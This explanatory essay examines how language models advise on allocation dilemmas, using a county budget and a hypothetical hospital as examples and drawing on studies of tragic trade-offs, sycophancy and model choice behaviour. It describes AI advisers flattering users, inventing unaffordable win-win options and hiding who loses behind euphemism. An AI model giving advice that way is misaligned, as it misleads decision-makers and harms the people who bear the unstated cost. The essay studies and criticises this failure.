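# AI advice that invents win-win options instead of naming who bears the cost

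## Allocation dilemmas and the three kinds of trade-off

An allocation dilemma is a choice about a limited resource in which at least one group with a serious claim must go without. Hospitals face such choices over donor organs, and local governments face them over budgets. Some decision-makers now consult a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. One worry is that the model will propose another option that appears to spare everyone, although the money or time for it may not exist.

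Suppose a county finance officer tells an AI model that she has $600,000 left for next year. A day centre for 140 people with dementia costs $600,000 a year to run, and so does a minibus service that takes 90 rural patients to dialysis. The county board votes on Thursday, and she asks which of the two should close. The model replies that the county doesn't have to choose, because it can keep and even strengthen both services through "innovative partnerships" with charities, employers and health providers, and a phased move to shared premises.

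The reply reads well, but it leaves out who the partners would be, the extra $600,000 they would have to find every year, and what the board should do on Thursday if nobody has signed. It also leaves out that any of the 140 or the 90 people might lose something. The board still faces the same choice. If it funds both services at half strength and waits for partners, some of those people will go without anyway, and nobody will have decided which ones.

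A third option is any course of action other than the two first presented. It is an invented third option if it relies on money, time, consent or facts that the situation does not supply; the partnerships need both money and consent. A good adviser should often propose a third option. If the officer had overlooked a state grant for patient transport, pointing it out would be better than any recommendation about what to close.

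So it matters whether the two options really are the only ones. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, note that philosophers reserve "moral dilemma" for obligations that nobody could meet together. They use the term more loosely for their own 307 cases, to mean a clear conflict between two options, whether or not others are feasible. An allocation dilemma is a dilemma in the strict sense, so any plan that claims to spare everyone must be wrong somewhere. The officer's message alone does not show which kind of case she has. She may be mistaken about the budget, so an adviser is right to ask about it.

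### What people will and will not trade

Some allocation choices trouble people more than others, and psychologists attribute part of the difference to the values involved. A sacred value is one that people refuse to trade for money or convenience, such as human life. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) defined it as a value that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods. They added in a footnote that this describes what communities declare, and that their actual choices may contradict it. For example, a village that calls every life priceless still stops raising its flood wall at some height, even if a higher wall could save more lives.

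Trade-offs fall into three kinds, depending on whether the values in conflict are sacred or ordinary. Hanselmann and Tanner (2008) give examples of each in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*. A routine trade-off sets two ordinary values against each other, as when someone weighs a better-paid job against a shorter commute. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, as when a village that has just flooded must choose between improving its flood protection and improving the look of its square. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, as when the head of a company can pay for safer conditions in a factory or for an end to its pollution, but not for both.

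They gave such scenarios to 84 students in Zurich and asked how hard each decision was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Routine trade-offs averaged 2.89 and tragic ones 5.25. Taboo trade-offs were the easiest, at 2.34, because the sacred value, such as flood protection, settles the matter. A second experiment with 130 students found the same order, though tragic trade-offs stood out less sharply. Tragic trade-offs also produced the most negative feelings in both experiments. The students were only imagining themselves as mayors and chief executives, and their emotions were mild, so the order matters more than the exact numbers. Still, if any kind of choice makes people want a way out, it is presumably the tragic kind.

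Hanselmann and Tanner gave their participants no way to avoid the trade-off. In the factory scenario of the second experiment, management approves both projects, and participants then read that the two together exceed the budget. They answered on a scale running from one project to the other and could not propose a partnership.

The kind of trade-off a person faces depends partly on how the decision is described. Tetlock and colleagues wrote two versions of a hospital director's decision. In the tragic version, the director must choose which of two dying boys gets the only liver. In the taboo version, the director must choose between spending $1,000,000 on one boy's transplant and spending it on better equipment and on salaries to attract talented doctors. Equipment and doctors treat patients too, and the taboo trade-off starts to look tragic once those patients are mentioned. In *Thinking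 the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) writes that people who react to taboo trade-offs with outrage often go along with them once someone presents them as routine or tragic.

The county's decision can also be described in two ways. Closing the day centre to save $600,000 sounds like trading care for money. But the same closure can be described as a way to keep the dialysis patients' minibus, which makes it a trade-off between one group's health and another's. An adviser who leaves out one of the groups that would lose therefore changes the kind of choice the official thinks she is making.

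### Language models as advisers

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given the conversation so far, then selects one, adds it and repeats. Developers first tune the program's billions of internal numbers by having it predict the next fragment across an enormous body of writing, which leaves it able to write fluently about almost anything, including council budgets. They then use preference training to adjust the model towards answers that human or automated judges prefer. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives a small example. Anthropic had the model write two responses to each of a set of artificial requests for relationship advice, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they fitted the company's written principles. Repeated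 over many comparisons, this training makes the features that judges favour more common, but it does not by itself check factual claims, such as whether a charity with $600,000 exists.

Preference training may not be the main source of a model's habits, however. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tracked how models balanced competing values during this training. The choice of starting model and the text it had learned from had more lasting effects than the choice of feedback data or training method.

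Officials use these systems. In a survey reported in Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 27% of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Penta Group conducted the survey from February 3 to April 20, 2026, according to its *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026). The phrase "informs their perspective" is broad enough to cover both a background summary and a recommendation about what to cut. The most common uses were background research and writing and editing statements, memos and reports.

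That is less reassuring than it may seem, because a painless option can enter a decision through a draft memo as easily as through a direct answer. AI-drafted text does reach official decisions. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes how Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, asked ChatGPT in December 2025 to turn another county's proposed data-centre rules into an ordinance for his city. The chatbot wrote and edited most of the document, and the city council passed it 3–0 less than three months later.

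### Four answers that look similar

The finance officer could get several other unsatisfying replies, and a study that measures one of them may reveal little about invented third options.

The model could refuse to recommend a closure on the grounds that such decisions belong to elected officials. That would not help her, but she would know that she had no recommendation. The partnership reply gives her a recommendation, which she may take to the board believing that she has an answer.

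The model could instead list what each service costs, who uses it and what would follow from closing it, and then stop. This also leaves the decision to the officer, although such a list can be entirely honest about who loses. *The curve was stable the judgment was not*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, reports that coherent answers to value conflicts kept the conflict visible. Others wavered between incompatible commitments, fell back on generic safety language, or reassured the user without engaging with the conflict. The post adds that "failure did not always sound like failure". An invented third option is a form of this reassurance, and it is harder to spot than most because it is presented as a plan.

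The most similar failure is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic describes it as agreeing excessively with a person's perspective when a challenge is warranted. The company's automated grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position under pressure, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The partnership reply might pass much of that check, since the officer stated no view and applied no pressure. Varying the officer's stated preference is one way to distinguish the two failures. The model is being sycophantic if it backs closing the minibus when she leans that way and backs closing the day centre when she leans the other way. If it proposes partnerships whatever she favours, agreement with her stated view cannot be the explanation. Sycophancy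 could still play a part, because nearly every official would like to hear that nobody has to lose, and a model could be catering to that wish even if she never expressed it.

Finally, the model could recommend closing the day centre but hide the harm by saying that families will "benefit from more flexible community-based support". This answer doesn't invent a third option, but like the partnership reply, it leaves out the 140 people affected. Being candid about a recommendation means saying plainly who is worse off under it, and by how much. Here the model would have to write that 140 people with dementia will lose their day centre, that their families will have to find or provide the care themselves, and that the budget contains nothing to replace it.

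### A hypothesis in three parts

That language models lean towards painless advice in allocation dilemmas is a hypothesis to be tested. It combines three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false:

- Models prefer a compromise when one is on offer. A compromise keeps part of each original aim and gives up part of each. Asked to choose between closing the day centre, closing the minibus and running both at half capacity, a model would pick half capacity more often than the facts justify.
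- Models invent a third option unprompted. Given only the two closures, a model would write a further course of action that depends on resources nobody has mentioned.
- Models omit the losers. Whatever the recommendation, the answer would not state who is worse off.

A compromise can be candid about who loses, as in "Run both at half capacity, which means that 70 people lose their place at the day centre and 45 lose their ride." A firm recommendation to close the minibus, with no compromise or invented option, can still fail to mention the patients who would lose their ride.

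Existing tests seldom cover all of this at once. Choi and colleagues do test choosing and writing separately. In one task, people and models select among four options, and in the other they write their own alternatives. The study also distinguishes a compromise from a reframed alternative, which changes the question by bringing in a new principle, an absent stakeholder or a different time span. The county's "innovative partnerships" are a reframed alternative because they bring in charities and employers who weren't previously involved. But the writing task requires alternatives, so it cannot show how often models offer them unprompted. It also limits each alternative to about 25 words, which leaves hardly any room to say who loses.

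Models' answers also need to be compared with people's, because people like compromises too. Choi and colleagues cite a war-dilemma experiment by Guzmán and colleagues in which 71% of 1,745 participants made a compromise judgment in at least one condition. A model that often compromises may be doing what people do.

Some evidence points against the hypothesis. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025) gave ethically difficult scenarios to versions of Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek. The models recognised tragic trade-offs as difficult, then chose between the two sacred values with greater certainty than human participants did. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares models with people on kidney allocation, also found models rigid. They often would not weigh a patient's serious crimes against, for example, having dependent children, even where people would. Neither result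 suggests that models avoid hard choices. But in both studies the researchers set the options, and a model that chooses firmly among those may still propose partnerships when its answer is open-ended.

A firm choice also doesn't refute the claim that AI advice leaves out the people who lose, because a model can be very sure that the minibus should be cut and never mention the 90 people who ride it. In the Ash Center's *Q&A* on the *Crocodile Tears* study, the researchers argue that a model answering such questions should set out its reasoning, its trade-offs and the weight it gives to each value.

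## Telling a workable third option from an invented one

The finance officer's dilemma disappears if someone can find a plan that costs no more than $600,000 and gives both groups what they need. To test for this, the adviser can write down the minimum each group must receive for its claim to count as met, then look for the cheapest plan that meets every minimum. If that plan fits the budget, the dilemma was false and the adviser should recommend the plan. If it exceeds the budget, every affordable plan leaves at least one group below its minimum, and the dilemma is tragic.

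Running both county services as they are costs $1.2 million, twice the budget. But C may be lower than that, because the 90 patients need to reach dialysis but not necessarily by minibus. Suppose shared taxis could take them for $200,000, and the day centre could move into a half-empty school and run for $400,000. Then C is $600,000, which the budget covers, and nobody has to go without. A workable third option lowers C, as the taxis do, or raises B, as finding an overlooked state grant would. An invented one is presented as if it did one of these but changes neither figure.

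Besides being affordable, the plan must be ready in time, and the people it depends on must be willing to agree to it. For example, the school might refuse to share its building. An adviser can still suggest a plan when it's uncertain whether people will agree, as long as the adviser says how likely they are to agree and what happens if they don't.

The result also depends on where the minimums are set. If one morning a week at the day centre counts as enough for someone with dementia, the county can probably afford to serve everyone. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum faces the same difficulty in her theory of justice, which holds that governments owe every citizen a threshold level of ten basic capabilities, such as bodily health. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) notes that if the threshold is too high, tragic conflicts will be everywhere and no ingenuity will resolve them. If it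 is too low, governments will meet it easily and still give people less than human dignity seems to require. She wants a level that is "aspirational but not utopian". The finance officer should settle the minimums before she sees any plans, because otherwise they may drift down to whatever the most attractive plan provides.

### Five ways to escape the budget

The partnerships the model offered the officer assume there will be more money. Because the cost recurs, even a one-off gift would only postpone the problem to next year. Experts can make the same mistake. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter published by the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank in Canada, quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz on a standard remedy for monopolies such as water companies, in which the government subsidises the firm and makes it charge a low price. Stiglitz pointed out that this ignores how the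 government will raise the money.

A model could instead shift the cost without saying so, by suggesting that "families and neighbours take on a greater role in care". This would save the county $600,000, but 140 households would do the work, and some of the carers would have to give up paid jobs. Nussbaum observes that many American women already forgo employment to look after children or elderly relatives. The plan appears to fit the budget only because the budget doesn't count the carers' time.

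Another way to avoid the choice is to postpone it, as in "fund both services for six months, then review". Running both for six months would use the board's entire $600,000, so at the review it would have to close both services instead of one. Waiting can make sense if the board expects relevant news, for example if the state will announce its transport grants in May, but then the adviser should name the news and the date.

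The model could also propose a task force of patients, carers and clinicians to "develop a shared solution". There are good reasons to let such a group decide who loses, since its members know things the officer doesn't and may have a better right to choose. But the group would still have the same $600,000. In *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025), the legal scholar Jiawei Zhang similarly argues that showing an AI system is unreliable isn't enough to justify putting human overseers in charge of it, because the humans might do no better.

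Finally, a plan can be too vague to cost. Nobody can show that "an integrated, person-centred model of care and mobility" exceeds the budget, because the services it would provide are unspecified. The officer could ask who will drive the patients on the first Monday and who will pay the driver. People may rate such a plan highly without asking these questions, so a model-written option can score well even if it is unaffordable. Governments use similar escapes, such as budgets that count on savings nobody has identified.

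### A hypothetical hospital

When a plan depends on money that has a real chance of arriving, the adviser needs a way to account for the odds. For example, a regional hospital might have $6 million and be able to open one of two units. A rural emergency unit would prevent 4 deaths a year, and a dialysis unit would prevent 9. An AI model instead proposes telehealth, with specialists guiding local nurses through emergencies and supervising home dialysis by video. This would prevent 11 deaths a year, 8 among kidney patients and 3 among emergency patients.

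But the telehealth plan costs $9 million, and nobody has promised the extra $3 million. If the hospital can't raise it, it will have spent a year looking for the money and will then open the dialysis unit with the $6 million it has.

The table gives the number of deaths that each course would prevent over three years.

| Course of action | Kidney patients | Emergency patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
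| Open the emergency unit now | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Open the dialysis unit now | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Try telehealth, and the money comes | 24 | 9 | 33 |
| Try telehealth, and the money doesn't come | 18 | 0 | 18 |

If p is the chance that the money comes, trying telehealth prevents 33p + 18(1 − p) deaths on average. Opening the dialysis unit now prevents 27, and the two options are equal when p is 0.6. So if the total number of deaths is all that matters, the hospital should try telehealth only if the money has at least a 60% chance of coming.

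That figure favors telehealth because it assumes that the service starts on the first day if the money comes. If a successful appeal takes six months, telehealth prevents 27.5 deaths at best, and the chance of getting the money would need to be 95%. If it takes a year, the best case is 22 deaths, and the dialysis unit prevents more whatever the odds. Over ten years, again with a start on the first day, a 31% chance is enough, so an adviser who likes the plan could make it look sensible just by picking a longer period.

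Somebody loses in every row of the table. If the dialysis unit opens now, 12 emergency patients who would have lived with an emergency unit die over three years. If the emergency unit opens, 27 kidney patients die whom dialysis would have saved. If someone funds telehealth, 3 kidney patients and 3 emergency patients die whom their own unit would have saved, and the funder can't spend the $3 million on anything else. If the telehealth money never comes, 9 kidney patients die during the lost year, and the 12 emergency patients die as well.

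The table also shows that kidney patients do worse with telehealth than with an immediate dialysis unit even if the money comes, which can't be seen in the totals. At a 60% chance of getting the money, trying telehealth prevents an average of 21.6 deaths among kidney patients, down from 27, and 5.4 among emergency patients, up from none. The plan that seemed to help everyone risks kidney patients' lives to help emergency patients. That may be worth doing, since the emergency patients otherwise get nothing, but the hospital's board should know that it is taking this risk.

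Counting every death equally leaves out how many years of life each prevented death adds, which the board might care about. Suppose preventing an emergency death gives someone 40 more years of life on average, because many of the patients are young, and preventing a kidney death gives 8. Over three years the emergency unit then gains 480 years of life and the dialysis unit 216, so the emergency unit ranks first instead of the dialysis unit. The count also leaves out pain, disability and long journeys to hospital, as well as fairness, which would matter if rural residents already had the worst health care in the region.

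Moral theories disagree about how to weigh these. Stein (2009) sets out the main positions in *Nussbaum*, a utilitarian critique of Nussbaum's theory of justice. Utilitarians help whoever would gain the most welfare, and egalitarians help whoever is worst off. Prioritarians give the worst off extra weight but not absolute priority. None of these positions is the same as counting deaths, so an adviser who relies on a death count should say so, because the board may hold a different view.

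### Third options that worked

Better options are still worth looking for. Kidney exchange is a third option that eased a real shortage. A patient with kidney failure may have a spouse willing to donate a kidney, but incompatible blood types or antibodies can rule out the transplant. The patient then stays on the waiting list, and the spouse doesn't donate.

In 1986 the transplant surgeon Felix Rapaport proposed that such couples swap. Say Ann has blood type A and her husband has type B, while Ben has type B and his wife has type A. Ben's wife can give a kidney to Ann, and Ann's husband can give one to Ben. The swap uses only kidneys that people have already offered, and each donor has a reason to consent because their own partner gets a kidney.

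Turning the idea into a service took years. Surgeons carried out the first exchange in South Korea in 1991 and the first in the United States at Rhode Island Hospital in 2000. In 2004 the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver published methods for finding good sets of swaps among many couples. In 2007 Congress confirmed that a swap doesn't break the federal ban on paying for organs.

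A donor could also back out once their own partner had a kidney, and no court would force them to go ahead, so surgeons operated on both couples at the same time. Chains that begin with a donor who wants nothing in return made simultaneous surgery less necessary, because if someone drops out, the next couple is disappointed but hasn't yet given up a kidney. In 2009, Michael Rees and colleagues described a chain of ten transplants.

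Exchanges now provide more than 1,000 of the roughly 28,000 kidneys transplanted in the United States each year. Around 90,000 people there are still waiting. Many of them have no willing donor, so they have no one to swap. Patients with type O blood are also hard to match because they generally need a type O donor, and type O donors can give to people of any blood type, so they can usually donate directly to the person they want to help without an exchange.

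Even one of the best third options in medicine can leave some people worse off, so it is worth asking who they are. In one variant of the scheme, called list exchange, the donor gives a kidney to a stranger on the waiting list, and in return the donor's partner gets priority for a kidney from someone who has died. Typically the donor has type A or B blood and the partner has type O. Type O patients who were already on the list then wait longer, because a kidney they could have used goes to the partner.

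Research on negotiation explains more generally where such options come from. In *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury advise negotiators to look past each side's position (what it demands) to its interest (why it demands it). They tell of two children who quarrel over an orange and cut it in half, though one wants only the fruit to eat and the other wants only the peel for a cake. The first child could have had all the fruit and the second all the peel.

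The psychologist Dean Pruitt described five routes to agreements that serve both sides:

- The parties expand the pie, by finding more of whatever is scarce.
- One side gets its way and compensates the other with something unrelated.
- Each side gives way on the issue it cares less about, which negotiators call logrolling.
- One side gets its way, and the parties reduce what this costs the other.
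- The parties find a new option that serves the interests behind both positions, which Pruitt called bridging.

This list helps the finance officer's adviser because only the first route needs more of the scarce resource. The taxis are an example of cutting costs, since patients would lose the minibus but still get a ride. If patients travel at seven and the day centre collects people at ten, one vehicle might serve both, which would be bridging.

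But each route depends on a fact about the people involved. Logrolling requires that they rank the issues differently, and the children could both have been satisfied only because one wanted the fruit and the other the peel. In Tetlock and colleagues' hospital scenario, the two dying boys both need the liver for the same reason. Negotiators can also refuse a bad deal, whereas the people with dementia won't be in the room on Thursday to refuse one. Fisher and Ury recommend inventing options first and judging them later, which is sensible as long as someone does judge them.

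### When to stop looking

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people often stop looking for alternatives too early. The main example in *The Third Alternative* (Yudkowsky, 2007) is the argument that parents should lie to children about Santa Claus because the belief gives them a sense of wonder and makes them behave. This argument compares the lie only with doing nothing. Parents could also take their children to watch a Space Shuttle launch, or praise them for good behaviour. Yudkowsky suspects that many people who argue this way don't want to find a better policy, because it would take away their excuse for the one they defend. He suggests spending five minutes, measured by a clock, trying to think of alternatives.

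Commenters on the essay raised two good objections. One had spent the five minutes and found nothing that served Santa's several purposes equally well. Others pointed out that parents can tell children about Santa and also take them to a shuttle launch, so the example never forced a choice. A limited budget does force a choice, because the county can spend its $600,000 only once, however many good uses it thinks of.

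Yudkowsky also more briefly describes the opposite error. When people find a policy that helps others but hurts themselves, they keep looking and tell themselves they want something even more helpful. An official who dreads announcing a closure has the same motive to keep looking, and an adviser who always has another idea makes it easy.

A deadline helps here too. Suppose the hypothetical hospital asks a foundation for the $3 million and the foundation promises an answer within a month. Dialysis would save 9 lives in a year, so a month's delay would lose a twelfth of that, less than one life on average. If telehealth could start as soon as the foundation agreed, a 13% chance of approval would justify the wait. An open-ended search that may take a year would need a much higher chance of success.

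The essayist Scott Alexander suggests a way to find out whether someone is using a third option to avoid a question. He asked a friend whether a doctor should kill a healthy traveller and use the organs to save ten patients. The friend answered that the traveller's organs probably wouldn't be compatible with all ten, which is medically sound but doesn't answer the moral question. When Alexander asked what the doctor should do in "the least convenient possible world", where the organs are compatible with everyone, the friend wouldn't say.

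In the officer's least convenient world, no partner signs and no grant exists. An adviser who can still say which service should close was offering the partnerships as an improvement, while one who can't was using them to avoid the choice. Some critics worry that this method trains people to give up on creative solutions to real problems, which is a fair concern if people consider the inconvenient case instead of searching for solutions. The officer can ask after the search, "If this falls through by Thursday, what do you recommend?"

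### Tragedy as a reason to prevent the next one

In *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), Nussbaum argues that it isn't enough to decide well in the case at hand. She separates the obvious question, what to do, from the tragic question, whether any of the available options is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis, such as the sums about telehealth, helps with the obvious question, but it often hides the tragic one by making the obvious question seem like the only one.

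People can face a tragic choice and still know which option is better. Nussbaum cites Eteocles, a character in Greek tragedy who kills his brother because otherwise his whole city would be destroyed. The city's destruction would clearly have been worse, but the killing was still a horrible wrong. An adviser can therefore recommend an option firmly and also say that it wrongs someone. A decision-maker who hears only the recommendation may think there is nothing left to consider. Nussbaum wants people to also ask how to reach a future in which nobody has to make such a choice.

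Nussbaum's best example comes from India, where some poor parents keep their children out of school because the family needs the children's wages to survive. Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a nutritious midday meal that, by her account, was worth more than the lost wages. She writes that the programme "virtually wiped out illiteracy in the state", which probably gives it too much credit, since Kerala had invested in schools for generations. The Supreme Court of India later made the meal compulsory in all government schools.

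The meal was a third option for the state government, which had a budget and could change school hours. A mother deciding that week whether to send her son to school or to work couldn't have chosen it. An adviser who suggested flexible school hours to her would have been inventing an option, though the same suggestion would have been excellent advice for a minister. So the test has to be whether the person asking has the budget and powers to carry out the option.

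Stein doubts that tragedies of this kind will ever become rare. Some people will never reach the threshold for health or a normal lifespan, however much anyone spends on them, but more spending can nearly always help them a little, so their claims could absorb every dollar a country has. Even the richest countries will therefore always face a conflict between these people and others below the threshold, and it needn't mean that society has gone wrong. Stein also complains that Nussbaum has no principle for settling such conflicts. Nussbaum has written that what to do next, when a country can't secure everything, is "a purely practical question".

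This second complaint matters more to the finance officer. The board has to answer the practical question on Thursday, and it can't choose between the closures just by knowing that both would wrong someone. Nussbaum offers some help: she says governments should immediately move people closer to the threshold, even if they can't get everyone over it. For example, a country that can't yet afford secondary school for all can equalise access to primary school. But this doesn't help the board decide whether to put the dialysis patients or the people with dementia first.

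### Demsetz and the free lunch

In *Information and Efficiency*, the economist Harold Demsetz (1969) criticised what he called the nirvana approach to public policy, in which economists compare an imperfect real arrangement with an ideal one that exists only on paper and conclude that the real one is inefficient. He wanted them to compare real arrangements with each other.

Demsetz was criticizing Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private companies invest too little in invention and that government or another non-profit body should therefore pay for research. Demsetz replied that looking only at companies can't show whether government would do better. The Fraser Institute chapter compares this to a skating judge who watches one of two contestants and then gives the prize to the other without seeing them skate. Demsetz called this mistake the "grass is always greener" fallacy.

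Demsetz found a "free lunch" fallacy in Arrow's treatment of risk. Arrow had noted that the economy lacks markets for certain contracts that would let inventors pass their risk to people more willing to bear it. Demsetz replied that if setting up those markets would cost more than they are worth, calling their absence a defect means ignoring scarcity. He compared this to mining companies, which nobody calls inefficient for leaving some iron ore in the ground when it would cost too much to dig out. A third fallacy, "people could be different", assumes away ordinary human behaviour, such as taking less care once insured.

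All three fallacies could appear in the case for telehealth. If the model lists the dialysis unit's faults but leaves out what could go wrong with video links, it commits the "grass is greener" fallacy. If it counts the 11 prevented deaths but leaves out the missing $3 million, it commits the "free lunch" fallacy. A plan that works only if every patient does home dialysis correctly may rest on the "people could be different" fallacy.

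But Demsetz's argument doesn't show that every proposal for something new rests on free-lunch thinking. He only assumed for the sake of argument that the missing markets would cost too much. The Fraser Institute chapter goes further and calls their absence a market success. Kidney exchange is a good reason not to go that far. It was absent everywhere until 1991 because surgeons and hospitals hadn't yet organised swaps, not because swaps cost more than they were worth. An adviser should ask why nobody is using an option, and will sometimes find that nobody has tried it.

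### What an adviser owes

If an affordable plan meets every claim, the adviser should recommend it and say what it costs, when it would start and who must agree to it. Even then, somebody may be slightly worse off. Some people with dementia would find the move to a school building distressing, and the adviser should tell the board that before it votes.

If the plan depends on something uncertain, the adviser should give the decision-maker an estimate of the odds and a reason for it, such as a letter from the foundation or its record with similar requests. The adviser should also set a date for giving up and say what to do then. The estimate will often be rough, but "this makes sense only if the money has at least a 60% chance of arriving, and I know of no donor" is still far more useful than a paragraph about partnerships. The board also needs to know who bears the risk during the wait, which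 in the hypothetical hospital is the kidney patients.

If no affordable plan meets every claim, the adviser should say so and name who would go without under each option. If asked for a recommendation, the adviser should also give one and state the moral view behind it. For example, the adviser might tell the finance officer to keep the minibus, because people who miss dialysis can die within weeks, and add that this puts survival ahead of the daily lives of 140 people with dementia and their families. The board may weigh these two concerns differently. The adviser can then suggest ideas for next year, such as applying for a state transport grant, but shouldn't present them as help for the people who lose their places now.

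## What models do when forced to choose and when left free

A model might answer the finance officer's open question by writing about partnerships, but name a service to close if she allowed it only two answers. Nearly all the research on how models handle hard trade-offs restricts their answers in some way, and the restrictions affect the findings.

### How people answered

Hanselmann and Tanner wrote the scenarios that researchers later gave to language models. One scenario in the second experiment was a choice between a safer factory and less pollution. Participants rated five statements about each project before they learned that the company couldn't afford both. One statement was that the project is about something "that we should not sacrifice, no matter what the benefits". After rating their feelings and the difficulty of the decision, participants marked their choice from 1 (clearly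 for the first option) to 7 (clearly for the second). Difficulty, also rated on a seven-point scale, averaged 3.11 for taboo trade-offs, 3.77 for routine ones and 4.64 for tragic ones.

Hanselmann and Tanner studied difficulty and emotion, so they didn't analyse which options people chose, but they published the averages. Answers averaged 3.93 for the factory scenario and 3.96 for a second tragic scenario, which set flood protection against job training for unemployed teenagers. Both are just below the midpoint of 4.

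Many participants favoured one option or the other, but the two sides roughly balanced out. The standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average, were 2.07 and 1.95. The standard deviation would be zero if everyone had marked 4, and 2 if the answers had spread evenly over all seven points.

People don't always split evenly over tragic trade-offs. In the first experiment, the factory scenario set safety against the jobs of a third of the workforce. Answers averaged 2.79, a clear lean towards safety.

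### The same scenarios with four models

In April 2025, Hubbard and colleagues gave the second experiment's protocol to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek V3. They ran each model 15 times, each time in a new conversation. Each of the 60 trials contained one taboo, one tragic and one routine trade-off.

The models' difficulty ratings were fairly similar to people's, except that the models rated choosing between a better salary and a shorter commute as at least as hard as choosing between workers' safety and pollution. Routine trade-offs like the first averaged 4.93, tragic ones like the second averaged 4.69, and taboo ones averaged 2.30. The high routine average was mostly due to Claude, which rated the job decision at 5.61 and the tragic ones at 4.60. GPT-4o reproduced the human order in 13 of its 15 trials.

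The choices differed more from people's. The table shows the number of trials in which the models leaned each way.

| Trade-off | First option | Midpoint | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Tragic | 52 | 6 | 2 |
| Routine | 26 | 31 | 3 |

In 86.67% of the tragic trials, the models favoured worker safety or flood protection, whichever the scenario offered. They took the midpoint in 10% of tragic trials and in 51.67% of routine ones. The study is titled *Crocodile Tears* because the models described the tragic decisions as hard but usually favoured the same side.

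The mismatch is weaker evidence of insincerity than the title suggests, because a person can find a decision agonising and still make it the same way every time. In tragic choices, the models leaned only moderately towards the first option, averaging 2.65 compared with 1.48 for taboo trade-offs, but their answers were notably consistent across trials.

Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because 15 runs of one program aren't like 15 people with different upbringings, but it still matters in practice. A hundred officials who put the same tragic choice to a hundred human advisers would probably get varied advice. If they all asked the same model instead, most might get the same recommendation, and none would know that other views were common.

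Hubbard and colleagues also overstate the contrast with people when they write that human participants choose "pretty much at random" in both tragic and routine trade-offs. The averages from 2008 fit that description for the tragic trade-offs in the second experiment, but answers to the routine one averaged 2.74, a lean towards the better salary.

The order of the options is another complication. Hanselmann and Tanner randomised it, but Hubbard and colleagues list safety or flood protection as option 1 throughout and don't mention swapping the two. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites documented biases in models towards options in particular positions, and presents every pair of situations in both orders for that reason. People's moral judgments also shift with order, and nobody has settled whether the effect is larger in models. A bias towards the first option probably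 doesn't explain most of the *Crocodile Tears* result, because it should have affected the routine trade-offs too, and there the models chose the midpoint more often than the first option.

The midpoint is the closest thing to a third option in this test, and it could mean either "I can't decide" or "split the money". The models chose it in only six tragic trials, which is evidence against the idea that they avoid tragic choices whenever they can, at least when they must pick from fixed answers.

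### "Do both" in business advice

A study of business advice comes closer to showing a model giving an answer outside the options offered. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Fortune article, describes the study, which was led by Esade Business School in Barcelona. The researchers ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They described a tension in a company and asked the model to choose between two solutions, such as favouring long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to replace workers' tasks or assist workers.

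The models usually clustered around the same strategy, although their choices should have varied from case to case if they were responding to each company's circumstances. In many cases the preference persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for pros and cons. The researchers call this advice "trendslop" because it follows managerial fashion. They think the models pick up the good or bad associations that words carry in their training text, where "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated.

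A smaller test had similar results. Deokjin Choi's *Exploring Bias and Flexibility in LLM Strategic Decision-Making* used six scenarios based on the history of the carmaker Tesla and found that models chose technology leadership too often. Their choices also changed when the scenario named the company.

When researchers offered models two business strategies, the models usually picked one, and their choices were predictable. But Rogelberg also reports that ChatGPT sometimes rejected the choice and recommended both, which resembles the reply the finance officer got. Rogelberg doesn't say how often this happened and attributes it only to ChatGPT.

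"Do both" is also often good business advice. A firm that automates its invoicing and gives its designers software to help them work may do better than if it applied one policy everywhere. These trade-offs are mostly routine, and a compromise takes some money or focus but doesn't deprive anyone of medical treatment. If the firm has the budget for only one project, however, it can't afford to do both. A count of "both" answers would mix these two cases, so a study would also need to count how many of those answers the company could afford.

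The researchers suggest using models to generate alternative solutions and find blind spots. A habit of looking beyond two options helps with both.

### Letting models decline

Researchers can measure part of the effect of forcing a choice by also offering models a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the option to answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing two values. When the question was about values in general, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. If the models had been forced to pick one of the two values, each of those replies would have counted as a preference.

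The models also differed when the researchers replaced the general question with a concrete scenario. Two generations of Llama mostly kept choosing a side, while small Mistral models gave neutral answers in nearly every scenario. The researchers excluded the neutral answers from their main analysis because they wanted to rank each model's values, and many ties would have made that impossible. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it removes the answers needed to measure how often models avoid a choice.

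Answering "depends" is different from inventing a third option. It may even be the best answer to a general question, such as whether honesty matters more than loyalty, when no details are given. It would be a worse answer to the finance officer's question, because she has given the details.

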